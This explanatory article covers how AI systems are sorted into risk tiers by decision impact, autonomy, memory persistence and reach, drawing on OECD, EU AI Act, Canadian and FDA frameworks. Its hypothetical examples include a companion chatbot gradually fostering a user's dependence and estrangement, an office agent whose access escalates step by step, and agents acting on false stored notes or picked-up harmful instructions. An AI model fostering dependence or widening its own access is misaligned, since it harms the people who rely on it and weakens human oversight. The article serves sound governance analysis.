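# Classifying the risk of AI systems by decision impact and by memory, persistence and population reach

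## What risk tiers are and why one scale can mislead

AI risk classification sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, so that the more dangerous ones receive more scrutiny. Legislators use it to decide which systems should face legal requirements. Companies use it to decide which of their projects need extra testing or human supervision, and which to drop. Most schemes use one scale, usually how much damage a wrong decision would do. This works reasonably well for software that scores loan applications, but less well for a chatbot that keeps someone company every evening for a year, or for a software agent that does office work and remembers what it did last week.

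Classifying an AI system usually means assigning it to a risk tier. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, defines tiers as categories of expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards and responses apply. The responses range from content filters on a released product to a halt in development. Deciding early what level of risk stops a release commits a company to that limit, so it has less room to argue once the product is finished and the launch date is near.

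The memo outlines four possible tiers, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". For example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both count as acceptable. If those chances were 95% and 5%, both might count as unacceptable. A tier therefore combines likelihood and severity into one label, so quite different systems can share it. Where the cutoffs should lie depends on how much risk a society will tolerate. Caputo and colleagues call this a political question that governments have so far left largely to the leading AI companies.

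### A system in use, not a model

A risk tier rates a system in a given use. The system includes the model, which is the trained program at its core, along with the data it draws on, the tools and permissions it has, and the people who act on its output. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) locates risk in the deployment of a system for a specific question or decision, not in the system as such. It splits that risk into system influence, meaning the weight an output carries next to other evidence, and decision consequence, meaning what follows if the output is wrong. Suppose two banks use the same model to predict whether borrowers will default. System influence is small at a bank where a loan officer weighs the prediction against payslips and an interview, but large at one where the officer simply follows the system's recommendation.

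The tools a model can use affect its risk as much as people's habits of use do. *The AI Risk Matrix*, a scheme from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, classifies a base model as a "tool" and the same model with a web browser and a code interpreter as an "agent", which belongs to another tier. Tools matter whether or not one accepts this vendor's scheme, because a program that can only produce text needs a person to carry out its mistakes.

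Much existing practice nonetheless rates models. The leading developers have mostly relied on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do on chosen tasks. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that these are relatively simple to run, but want to add estimates of who will use the system and in what settings.

Classifying systems by intended use can also mislead. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) discusses the criticism that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does this and so may fix the balance between competing rights before anyone has looked at the circumstances. The resulting rules can be too strict or too lenient. The paper favours assessing risk through scenarios in which several risk factors interact, which raises the question of how many factors a workable scheme can include.

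### The switch, the ladder and the matrix

Research on AI governance has names for three ways of sorting systems: the switch, the ladder and the matrix.

A switch is a yes-or-no test with a few conditions, and the rules apply to any system that meets all of them. A definition published by the engineering association IEEE in 2020 can serve as a switch. It covers computer-controlled systems that need little or no human intervention, reach decisions by independent inference and adapt to their context. It excludes a fixed program that only arranges information for a human decision-maker. People without technical training can remember and apply a switch, which is valuable in a large organisation. But a switch divides a continuum at a single point, so it can burden harmless projects with paperwork if its conditions are too broad, or miss risky ones if they are too narrow. It works best as a first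 filter, followed by closer scrutiny.

A ladder has several rungs of rising risk, with heavier duties on each. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed one with five levels, running from no regulation for the most innocuous systems to a ban on the most dangerous. Large firms already manage other risks in this manner, so a ladder slots into procedures they have, and because its rungs refer to harm and not to any particular technology it ages well. The difficulty lies in placing a system on it. Someone has to estimate severity and probability at the outset, and exact probabilities are seldom available. That person may also have an interest in the answer, since a high rating can delay or kill a project. (The EU AI Act combines the two forms: a definition decides what counts as an AI system, and risk levels follow.)

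A matrix rates several properties separately, such as the setting, the data, the model and the actions that follow from its output. It helps most in choosing safeguards because it records where a risk comes from, but it also takes the most staff time. Its dimensions overlap and affect one another, and categories that refer to current technology become outdated.

None of the three designs (switch, ladder and matrix) is simple, stable and well fitted to the risks all at once. A switch is a ladder with two levels, and a ladder is a matrix with one dimension. An organisation can therefore always derive a tier from a set of separate ratings by adopting a rule for merging them. But it cannot recover the ratings from the tier, because different sets of ratings can produce the same tier.

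### An early matrix: the OECD framework

A detailed early matrix comes from the OECD (2022), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body that adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. More than 60 experts took part in the work. The framework has five dimensions with 37 criteria between them:

- People & Planet: who uses the system, whom it affects, whether they can opt out or contest a result, and what it could do to their rights and well-being.
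- Economic Context: the sector, whether a disruption would affect essential services, how widely the system is deployed and how mature it is.
- Data & Input: where the data come from, whether they identify people, and how good they are.
- AI Model: how developers built the model, whether it goes on changing in use, and how far people can understand its outputs.
- Task & Output: what the system does and how autonomously it acts.

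Some criteria have graded answers. Breadth of deployment ranges from a pilot project, to "narrow" (such as one company or one small region), to "broad" (one sector in several countries), to "widespread" (across countries and sectors). Autonomy ranges from a system that cannot act on its own output, to one that acts if a human agrees, to one that acts unless a human vetoes, to one that acts with no human involved.

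The OECD's worked example of a credit-scoring system describes the system without assigning it a risk tier. The users are bank employees with no training in the system, and the people affected are consumers, who cannot opt out. The system could affect equality, property and access to economic rights. It serves a critical function, is broadly deployed and has low autonomy. The OECD left a method of risk assessment to later work, and its framework does not cover safeguards.

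The OECD tested its framework publicly in June 2021 and received over 850 survey responses, of which 151 fully classified one of seven example systems. Respondents agreed more about specific applications, such as credit scoring or the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, than about general ones such as voice assistants. Their answers were also more consistent on people and economic setting than on technical features, where many left blanks or said they were uncertain. The OECD concluded that its framework suits specific applications better than generic systems. When its experts classified GPT-3, a language model rather than a system with a fixed purpose, they had to acknowledge that most of its functions would depend on the final application.

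The framework comes close to covering memory. One criterion is whether a model evolves in use, meaning that the model itself changes in response to new data, but a chatbot can run on a frozen model and still keep months of conversation in a separate store. The framework also lists personalisation among the tasks a system may perform. No criterion covers how long a system keeps what a user has told it, or whether the user has come to treat it as a friend. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the document dates from February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT.

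### Terms for what a decision scale omits

A dimension is one property on which a system is rated, and a profile is the full set of its ratings, kept separate. Decision impact is how much harm a wrong decision or action by the system could do to those it affects. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person approving each step.

*Persistence* is how much a system retains from one interaction to the next, and for how long. A system that retains nothing is stateless.

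*Relationship depth* is how far a system is built for, or used in, a continuing personal relationship with a user. The definition includes use because some people will confide in a product that its maker sold as a writing aid.

*Population reach* is the number of people a system affects, directly or through others. Someone who receives a message from an AI agent counts, even if they have never opened the program.

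*Behavioural drift* is a change in how a deployed system behaves over time that nobody decided on. For example, an assistant might grow steadily more agreeable as its notes on a user pile up. The term does not cover updates that the system's maker planned and announced.

*Agentic escalation* is the step-by-step growth of an agent's access, or of the consequences of its actions, during a task or after it gets new permissions. For example, an agent that could only read a calendar in March may be sending invitations by May and paying invoices by autumn, though no single step looked large to whoever approved it.

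### Three invented systems

Three invented systems make the problem concrete. No real product stands behind any of them.

| Invented system | What it does | What it retains | Whom it serves or scores | Rating on decision impact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | Scores loan applications; a loan officer signs off on each decision | Nothing | 50,000 applicants a year | High |
| Companion chatbot | Converses with users; decides nothing about anyone | Its history with each user, for months | 5 million users | Low |
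| Office agent | Sends messages and edits records | Memory carried from task to task | 200 employees | Medium |

The ranking in the last column is sensible as a measure of decision impact. A wrong refusal can leave a family without a house. A misdirected message or an overwritten record usually does less harm, and someone can often correct it. The companion makes no decisions, so it poses no risk of this kind.

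Yet the companion holds months of private conversation with 5 million people, a hundred times as many as the loan model scores in a year. A security breach could expose all of it. One update could change the companion's manner towards every user on the same day, including those who depend on it. A user could also gradually come to rely on its advice about a marriage or an illness. None of these harms requires a decision about anyone, so a scale of decision impact does not measure them. This does not prove that the companion is dangerous. It may do many of its users good, and Caputo and colleagues mention relief from loneliness as a possible benefit of AI that is hard to weigh against risks. But the companion is rated "low" because it makes no decisions about people, and people may well take the rating to mean that it poses no risk.

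The office agent's "medium" rating describes a typical single action. But the agent might store a false note on Monday that a client has agreed to new terms, then rely on it in a message on Thursday. An employee who checks Thursday's message will find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in the agent's memory. If the firm then connects the agent to its payroll, the rating will no longer describe the current system. The headcount of 200 also leaves out the clients and suppliers who receive the agent's messages.

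The loan model's "high" rating is right about the stakes, but it doesn't show that some features reduce the risk while others increase it. The officer may catch errors, and because the model retains nothing, a mistake in one file cannot affect the next. However, if the model unfairly marks down a group of applicants, it will do so across all 50,000 files.

A single scale can in principle account for every kind of harm if harm is defined broadly enough. Expected harm, the quantity behind the tiers in the Oxford memo, can include leaked confidences and unhealthy dependence as well as wrongful refusals. In practice, someone has to estimate the total. Caputo and colleagues consider some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, inherently qualitative and hard to model in numbers, and the slow effects of a companion on its users look like another such case. Even a correct total would be a poor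 guide to action. If the loan model and the companion landed in the same tier, an appeals procedure would help only the refused applicants, and a limit on stored conversations would protect only the companion's users. The people responsible need the profile as well as the tier to choose between such measures.

No single standard pairs decision impact with memory, relationship and reach, but existing frameworks each cover part of what is needed. The OECD offers graded criteria for autonomy and breadth of deployment. *AI and Human Oversight* distinguishes an output's influence from its consequences, and Scale AI treats a model's agency as a separate dimension. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) covers agents that organisations build for their own use, scoring them on twelve dimensions and sorting them into three tiers. These frameworks rate different things, use different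 numbers of levels and were not designed to fit together, so anyone who combines them has to choose common levels and defend that choice.

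## Rating the impact of a system's decisions

To rate decision impact, the assessor identifies the decision and who an error would harm, rates that harm, and then rates how far the system's output determines the outcome. Recording the harm rating first prevents an assurance such as "a person always checks" from lowering it.

### The four steps

An assessor should describe the decision specifically enough that the system could get it wrong. "Supports lending" is too vague. "Should the bank lend this applicant this sum?" is specific enough, because the system could wrongly approve or refuse the loan. Many systems make several such decisions. The office agent, for example, chooses whom to write to, what to tell them and which record to change, so the assessor should rate each choice and keep the worst rating.

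Wrongly refusing a loan hurts the applicant, while wrongly approving one costs the bank money and can leave the borrower with a debt they cannot repay. Assessors who work for the bank may think of the bank's losses first. For example, *AI and Human Oversight* lists the consequences of a wrong loan decision as financial losses, regulatory penalties, reputational damage and breaches of fair-lending rules. These are mostly the bank's problems, and the list covers harm to the refused applicant only through the fair-lending rules. The rating in the example is still "high", but in a country with weak lending law the same reasoning could produce a lower rating for the same harm to applicants.

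The framework divides harm into severity, probability and detectability, which is the chance that someone notices an error before it does damage. Detectability can differ between two errors by the same system. When the loan model approves someone it should have refused, the bank eventually sees missed payments, but it never finds out that a refused applicant would have repaid, because it didn't make the loan. If wrongful refusals rise while the default rate falls, the bank could conclude that the model is improving.

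The last step is to rate system influence. The best-documented method for doing this comes from drug regulation.

### Influence and consequence in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models whose output helps to show that a drug is safe, effective or well made. It excludes drug discovery and office tasks such as drafting a submission. A developer first states the question the model will help answer, then describes the model's exact role and any other evidence relevant to the question. The risk depends on both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.

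Two hypothetical drugs illustrate the method. Drug A has a side effect that can be fatal. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours of observation after a dose, though some turned out to be at low risk. The developer wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants so that they can go home. Only the model would inform that decision, so its influence is high. A wrong prediction could leave someone at home with a life-threatening reaction, so the consequence is also high. The overall risk is therefore high.

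Drug B comes in vials that hold several doses, and an AI system checks the fill level of every vial from images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume independently in a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. The low influence rating is open to question, because the sample will probably reveal a fault that affects a whole batch, but only the AI system checks for a single underfilled vial outside the sample.

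The FDA asks developers to judge the consequence without regard to how they use the model, so extra checks can lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating. It recommends considering the severity and probability of the consequence, and mentions that some risk tools also count detectability. *AI and Human Oversight* requires all three. Neither document gives a formula for combining them, and the FDA openly relies on expert judgement.

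The FDA issued the guidance as a draft in January 2025, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, an overview page on the agency's website, still described it as a draft in mid-2026. Even a final version would not bind companies. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug rules across countries, adopted a related guideline, *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), in January 2026, and the FDA has announced it as final guidance. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the final text keeps both model influence and the consequences of a wrong decision in its assessment. Considering the two together therefore has official standing for modelling in drug development, though not for AI systems in general.

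*AI and Human Oversight* carries the pairing into other fields. Like the FDA's draft, it builds on a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. It combines the two ratings in a grid with five possible results:

| Overall risk | Ratings for influence and consequence |
|---|---|
| High | Both are high |
| Medium-high | One is high and the other medium |
| Medium | Both are medium, or one is high and the other low |
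| Low-medium | One is medium and the other low |
| Low | Both are low |

Loan approval has high influence and high consequence. A system that predicts which students will drop out has high influence and medium consequence, so its rating is medium-high. Automated scheduling of patient appointments has medium influence and low consequence, so its rating is low-medium.

The grid treats influence and consequence as interchangeable, so it can give the same rating to systems that few people would want to scrutinize equally. A program with complete control over the music in a shop would rate as medium, and so would a program that contributes one minor piece of evidence to a decision about surgery.

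The documents also differ on when to count a safeguard. The FDA lets Drug B's sample tests lower the influence rating before it works out the risk. *AI and Human Oversight* first rates the loan system as high on influence, then calls for a loan officer with final authority. Under the FDA's convention, that officer might have lowered the rating from the start. Either convention can work, but an organisation that mixes them could count the same officer twice, first to justify a lower rating and then as the safeguard that the rating requires.

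### The EU AI Act's route to "high-risk"

The EU AI Act lists the uses that legislators consider dangerous, so a company rating its product's potential harm mostly has to check whether the product is on the list. The European Commission presents the Act's four risk levels as a pyramid. The top level is unacceptable risk, which covers practices the Act bans. High-risk systems are next and carry the heaviest duties, followed by limited-risk systems and then minimal-risk systems, which have no mandatory requirements.

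Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) that this popular picture is inaccurate. "Limited risk" is a set of transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and these duties can also apply to high-risk systems. The pyramid also omits systems that work in a sensitive area without posing a significant risk. The Act has specific rules for these systems, and Gil Gasiola puts them in a separate level called "non-high risk". A series of yes-or-no questions describes the law better than a pyramid.

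A system can become high-risk in two ways. One is through product safety law. An AI system that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. The other is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- access to essential public and private services
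- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The entries under these headings are fairly specific. Under essential services, for example, Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud.

A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk label. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It recognises four cases:

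- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human judgement without proper human review. A tool that flags a teacher's unusual marks would be an example.
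- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by translating the documents.

In the FDA draft's terms, Annex III deals with consequence and Article 6(3) with influence. However, an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its influence is low. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The loan model does this when it scores an applicant, so none of the four exceptions can apply to it. A tool that only puts the same applicant's payslips in date order might qualify for one.

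The company that develops a system is the first to judge whether it qualifies for an exemption, and has to document its reasoning. It also has the most to gain from an exemption. Gil Gasiola points out that a company risks fines if it classifies its system too low, but takes on stricter rules than it needs to if it classifies the system too high.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027, and moved the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). (The Act also sets thresholds for general-purpose models, but these do not depend on the decisions of a particular system.)

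A list is quick to use and gives companies some certainty, but harmful uses that legislators left out do not receive a high rating. The companion chatbot is not in Annex III, so the main obligation under the Act is likely to be telling users that they are talking to an AI. The office agent is not listed either, but it would fall under the employment heading, with no change to the software, if the firm used it to monitor or evaluate its staff.

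### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government scores each system with a questionnaire. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The directive covers government decisions about matters such as benefits and permits, and does not apply to private companies. It has four levels:

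| Level | Impact of the decision | Reversibility and duration |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

The levels refer to people's rights, their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, their health and well-being, their economic interests, and the sustainability of ecosystems.

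Severity is easier to judge when assessors consider whether the harm can be reversed and how long it lasts. Suppose one error delays a benefit payment by a month and another wrongly ends a work permit, and the person affected loses the same amount of money in the first month in each case. The department can pay the late benefit in full. It can also restore the permit, but by then the person may have lost their job and left the country. An assessor who considered only the first month's loss would rate the two errors equally.

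The questionnaire has roughly a hundred questions, some about risks and some about the steps a department has taken to reduce them. Answers to the risk questions produce a raw score. A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score only if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation.

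A system with a raw score of 54% is in Level III. It stays there with 79% of the mitigation points, but with 80% its score falls to about 46% and it drops to Level II, even though a wrong decision would harm the person affected just as much. There is a case for a deduction that rewards departments for consultation, testing and documentation, but someone who sees only the final level cannot tell whether the system's decisions matter little or the department prepared well. Publishing the raw score next to the final one would make this clear.

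The questionnaire can handle unforeseen uses better than the EU's list can, but it requires more judgement from the people who fill it in, which they may exercise well or badly.

### Autonomy and the role left to the user

Autonomy belongs in the influence rating because it affects whether anyone can stop an error in time. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

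1. As an operator, the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over at any point.
3. As a consultant, the user supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a step that needs permission.
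5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but has no part in its work.

On this view, autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent can operate at the first level if its designer makes it wait for instructions, and a simple script can run unattended at the fifth.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use a different five-level scale, which describes what the system does. At level 0 it only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools with human confirmation, and at level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3 it works for long periods with delegated authority over external actions. At level 4 it can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. The two scales complement each other, because Feng's roles do not distinguish between an observer watching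 an agent that tidies a spreadsheet and an observer watching one that rents servers. Either rating can go out of date as an agent's access grows.

Toh and Jain argue that autonomy multiplies the consequence of any single malfunction. One reason is that an autonomous agent takes more steps before a person checks its work. Suppose each action has an independent 1% chance of error. The chance of at least one error between checks is 1% if a person checks every action, but 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, if the person checks every 50 actions. Later actions may also build on an error, which makes it harder to undo. Whether autonomy multiplies the consequence depends on the task, since 50 independent edits to a draft are much easier to reverse than 50 payments.

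The FDA is considering a similar approach for medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Its discussion paper of August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes rating a device on two axes. One axis runs from giving information without a recommendation to taking clinical action autonomously, and the other covers the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, according to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The paper has even less standing than the draft on drugs, because it is neither draft nor final guidance (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). Its design is still interesting because it puts advice and action on the same axis. The law firm Covington (2026) reads the paper as making risk depend partly on how strongly a tool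 directs users towards an action, even if it leaves the action to them.

### When advice amounts to a decision

A system that only advises can still determine the outcome if people almost never overrule it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, decides whether to grant a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on it.

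American regulators have faced the same problem in drug manufacturing. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had reportedly used AI to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The letter required an authorised person in the firm's quality unit to review and clear any output from an AI agent, but a signature is little evidence that anyone read the document. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the requirement leaves open how much review is enough.

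The loan officers' workload is a first clue to whether they can review applications themselves or must rely on the model's score. The model scores 50,000 applications a year. Ten officers would each handle about 20 files per working day and have time to read them. If there were only two, each would handle about 100, with less than five minutes per file, and would have little choice but to follow the score.

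The rate at which officers overrule the model is limited evidence of its influence. If the model were right 98% of the time, careful officers would overrule it only about 2% of the time, so a low rate would not clearly distinguish them from officers who never opened a file. To check whether officers are using their own judgment, the bank can ask them to judge a sample of applications before they see the score, then record how often the score changes their minds. It can also run a trial on closed files with a few deliberately wrong scores and count how many the officers catch. If they catch few, the model's influence is high, regardless of the officers' job description.

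Some critics doubt that human oversight can do what laws expect of it. *AI and Human Oversight* cites the argument that people cannot perform the oversight functions given to them, so oversight policies end up legitimising faulty algorithms. It also cites the concern that a person in the loop may take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Review could still be useful, since a well-designed trial might find officers who catch most errors, but these objections suggest that an organisation should have to demonstrate effective review before it claims a lower rating.

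### Rating the three systems

A simple rule is enough for the three invented systems. A system is rated 1 if a wrong decision would cause minor harm, 2 if moderate and 3 if severe. The assessor lowers the rating by one only if there is evidence that the system's output has little influence on the decision. Unlike the grid in *AI and Human Oversight*, this rule does not raise a system's rating for having full control over something trivial.

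The loan model rates 3. An applicant who is wrongly refused may win an appeal too late to buy the house, and wrongful refusals are hard to detect. An officer signs off on each decision, but a signature alone is not evidence of independent judgement. If a trial showed that officers mostly reach their own conclusions and treat the score as a minor factor, the rating could fall to 2. The model would still be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it profiles applicants.

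The office agent rates 2. It acts on its own output, so its influence is high and gives no reason to lower the rating. Most of its possible errors are moderate, such as sending confidential terms to the wrong client or overwriting a record that someone later needs. The firm can restore the record from a backup. It cannot unsend the message, but it can usually limit the damage. If the agent could also sign contracts for the firm, it would need a new rating, because that is a different decision.

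The companion chatbot rates 1. It doesn't approve or refuse anything, and it takes no action outside the conversation. If it recommends a dull film or gets a birthday wrong, the effect on the user is minor.

The companion's rating is the most debatable of the three. A user in crisis might ask it whether life is worth living, and one bad reply could do grave harm. An assessor could reasonably treat the choice of reply as a decision, and would then have to rate the companion 3. The case for a rating of 1 is that the companion's ordinary use involves no such decision. Raising the rating of every system that might receive such a message would also put most general chatbots at 3, and the scale would no longer distinguish between them. This argument is practical and will not satisfy everyone. At a minimum, the operator should record crisis conversations as a known exception and plan for them separately.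 If the operator advertised the companion as a source of medical or psychological advice, the exception would become the intended use, and the rating of 1 would no longer be defensible.

### Harm without a wrong decision

All of these methods begin with a decision that could be wrong. The FDA's draft defines consequence by the outcome of an incorrect decision, and Canada's questionnaire includes a question about how long the effects of a decision will last. Neither covers harm that builds up over many individually harmless exchanges.

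A user might exchange 20 messages with the companion every evening, or 7,300 in a year. She often complains about her sister, and the companion replies sympathetically each time. Any one of these replies would seem kind to an outside reader. By the end of the year, she has stopped calling her sister and takes her problems to the companion first. An assessor reading the log will not find a message to mark as the error. The severity of the worst exchange is low, and detectability has no clear meaning without a single event to detect. Adding up the ratings does not help, because the total is still zero if no single exchange does measurable harm.

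It is also not certain that the companion caused the change. She may have been drifting away from her sister anyway, and the conversations may have made a lonely year easier. A rating of 1 for decision impact cannot settle the question because it covers each evening separately. How far one evening's conversation can build on another depends largely on the companion's memory.

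## Rating memory and persistence

A companion chatbot may still run on an unchanged model after talking with someone every evening for a year. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's guide to AI memory, that talking to a model almost never changes it. Instead, the application around the model saves text about the user and includes some of it with later messages. An assessor rating persistence therefore has to find out what the application saves and how it uses that text, which testing the model alone won't show.

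*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on AI systems with lasting memory, calls an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions. State means any stored information that can affect what the system does later, including passwords, permissions, unfinished tasks and scheduled actions as well as memories. Running time is a poor guide to persistence, because an agent that runs once a day and reads the previous day's notes is always-on by this definition, while a program that runs continuously but clears everything between requests is not.

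### Where a system keeps its state

A single product can hold state in several places, and a fact that is easy to delete from one place may be almost impossible to remove from another.

| Place | Who can write to it | How long it lasts | Deletion and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window: the text the model receives for one reply | The user, the application, and any tool or document whose text the application adds | Until the reply is finished or newer text pushes it out | It disappears by itself, but leaves no record unless the application logs it |
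| Session store: messages, tool results and completed steps | The application | Usually one conversation or task | The application can clear it, or return to a saved checkpoint if it made one |
| Notes kept across sessions | Usually the model, sometimes the user | Months or years, until someone or an automatic rule removes them | The operator can delete a note, but summaries of it may survive |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever maintains the collection | Until someone edits or removes them | Removing a document leaves behind any notes the system made from it |
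| Memory shared between agents | Any agent or user with write access | As long as the shared store exists | A deletion has to reach every copy that other agents made |
| Model weights: the numbers that training sets | The developer, through training | Until the developer replaces the model | The developer can restore an earlier version of the whole model, but cannot delete one fact as if it were a row in a database |

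The last row applies to few products, because most do not change their weights in use. Some experimental systems adjust a small set of weights as they work, but Ding and colleagues found none that lets an operator trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and undo only that update.

Notes kept across sessions are harder to delete than they look. Suppose the companion's user asks it to forget everything she said about her sister, and the operator deletes those messages. The companion may already have written a summary that describes the user as "distant from her family" and used that summary to write a profile of her. Neither text names the sister, so a search for her name will not find them. Some systems "forget" old entries by ranking them lower in searches instead of deleting them, so the right question can still bring them back.

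Rollback is harder still, because it also covers actions the system took based on a bad entry. Ding and colleagues point out that "rollback" refers to three operations: restoring an earlier version of the memory, unwinding a half-finished task, and reversing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. The first is the easiest, but it can cause new damage. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before a payment may pay again, because its restored memory contains no record of the first payment.

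### The CERT/CC levels

A short published scale for memory appears in CERT/CC's *AIVSS Environment and Adaptation*, a draft from a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It belongs to AIVSS, a scheme for scoring security weaknesses in AI systems. The scale has three levels:

| Memory Use level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | "No persistence beyond the current interaction" | A model that scores each loan application afresh |
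| Local recall | "Remembers within a session or user context" | An assistant that keeps track of one conversation |
| Shared memory | "Persistent state across sessions, tasks, or teams" | An agent that carries notes from one job to the next |

CERT/CC combines the memory level with three other properties: how far the system reacts to signals from its surroundings, whether it can take on other identities, and how freely it works with other agents. Each of these also has three levels, so there are 27 possible settings for every level of memory. A decision table gives each setting one of three results. "Isolated" systems work in a narrow, stable context, "connected" ones adapt within controlled bounds, and "pervasive" ones adapt continuously to broad and changing inputs. Counting the results shows how much weight the table gives to memory:

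| Memory Use level | Isolated | Connected | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| Local recall | 1 | 19 | 7 |
| Shared memory | 0 | 8 | 19 |

Moving from stateless to local recall changes only 3 of the 27 results, while moving from local recall to shared memory changes 13. Other factors also affect the result. A system with shared memory is rated only "connected" if it works by itself, under one identity and without outside signals. A stateless system can be rated "pervasive" if it reacts to whatever happens around it and works freely with other agents. That rating for a stateless system seems right, since an agent can pick up a harmful instruction and act on it within a single task.

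The middle level is ambiguous. A companion that keeps a separate history for each user remembers "within a user context", but its state also persists across sessions. If it works alone, under one identity and without outside signals, the first description makes it "isolated" and the second makes it "connected". The definition of "isolated" rules out memory across sessions, which favours "connected". But that puts the companion at the same level as a store that fifty agents can write to, even though each of the companion's histories comes from only one person's conversations. The levels also don't account for who can correct or delete what the system has stored.

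### Duration or control

How long a system stores information affects its risk, because a larger store exposes more in a breach and older facts are more likely to be wrong. But ranking systems by duration alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a hospital's booking tool keeps each patient's preferred language for ten years, and only staff can change the entry. An email assistant keeps its notes for only a week, but it writes them from any message that arrives, including messages from strangers, so its memory is much easier to corrupt.

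Deleting by age can also remove the wrong things. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) follows an agent's memory over three weeks. The agent stores a project deadline of 15 March. A week later the deadline moves to 20 April, and the agent adds the new date without removing the old one, so a question about the deadline may return either date. In the final week the store fills up and the system discards entries by age, deleting the deadline but keeping a note about lunch preferences. The user has asked about the deadline every week, but the system does not use that information to choose what to keep.

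In *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, Orogat compares five kinds of database and six approaches to agent memory on four abilities: keeping entries by relevance, carrying a correction through to facts that depend on it, letting old content fade without destroying it, and updating the store when someone reads from it. None of them has all four. The comparison is somewhat biased, because the paper also presents a prototype built around the same abilities. The deadline example still shows that a shorter retention period can make a system less reliable.

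Ding and colleagues propose six questions about each stored item, and none of them is simply how long the item has been there:

- Authority: who or what allows the item to influence an action?
- Scope: for which users, tasks and tools may the system use it?
- Mutability: can anyone revise it, and does it expire?
- Provenance: where did it come from, and what has happened to it since?
- Recoverability: can anyone undo the decisions that relied on it?
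- Actionability: is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill the system can run, or a commitment to act?

The answer to the last question affects how strict the others should be. If the office agent stores the wrong phone number for a client, someone will reach the wrong person, but a faulty procedure for updating client records may damage every record the agent updates until someone notices.

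Researchers have studied storing information much more than controlling it. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it, but only 66 deal with forgetting and 27 with rollback. Authority is the least studied of the six properties, with 72 works. Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on deletion, permissions and recovery, so the gap probably isn't a result of how they searched. The gap is also narrowing, as the share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026.

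These figures count publications, so they would miss good deletion tools that a company never wrote a paper about. The counts also depend on judgement. A second coder, who labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first labels, reached an agreement score of 0.82 on the stages of storage and 0.74 on the six properties. An assessor therefore cannot determine from the survey whether a particular product has weak controls, but the survey does give good reason to ask for a demonstration.

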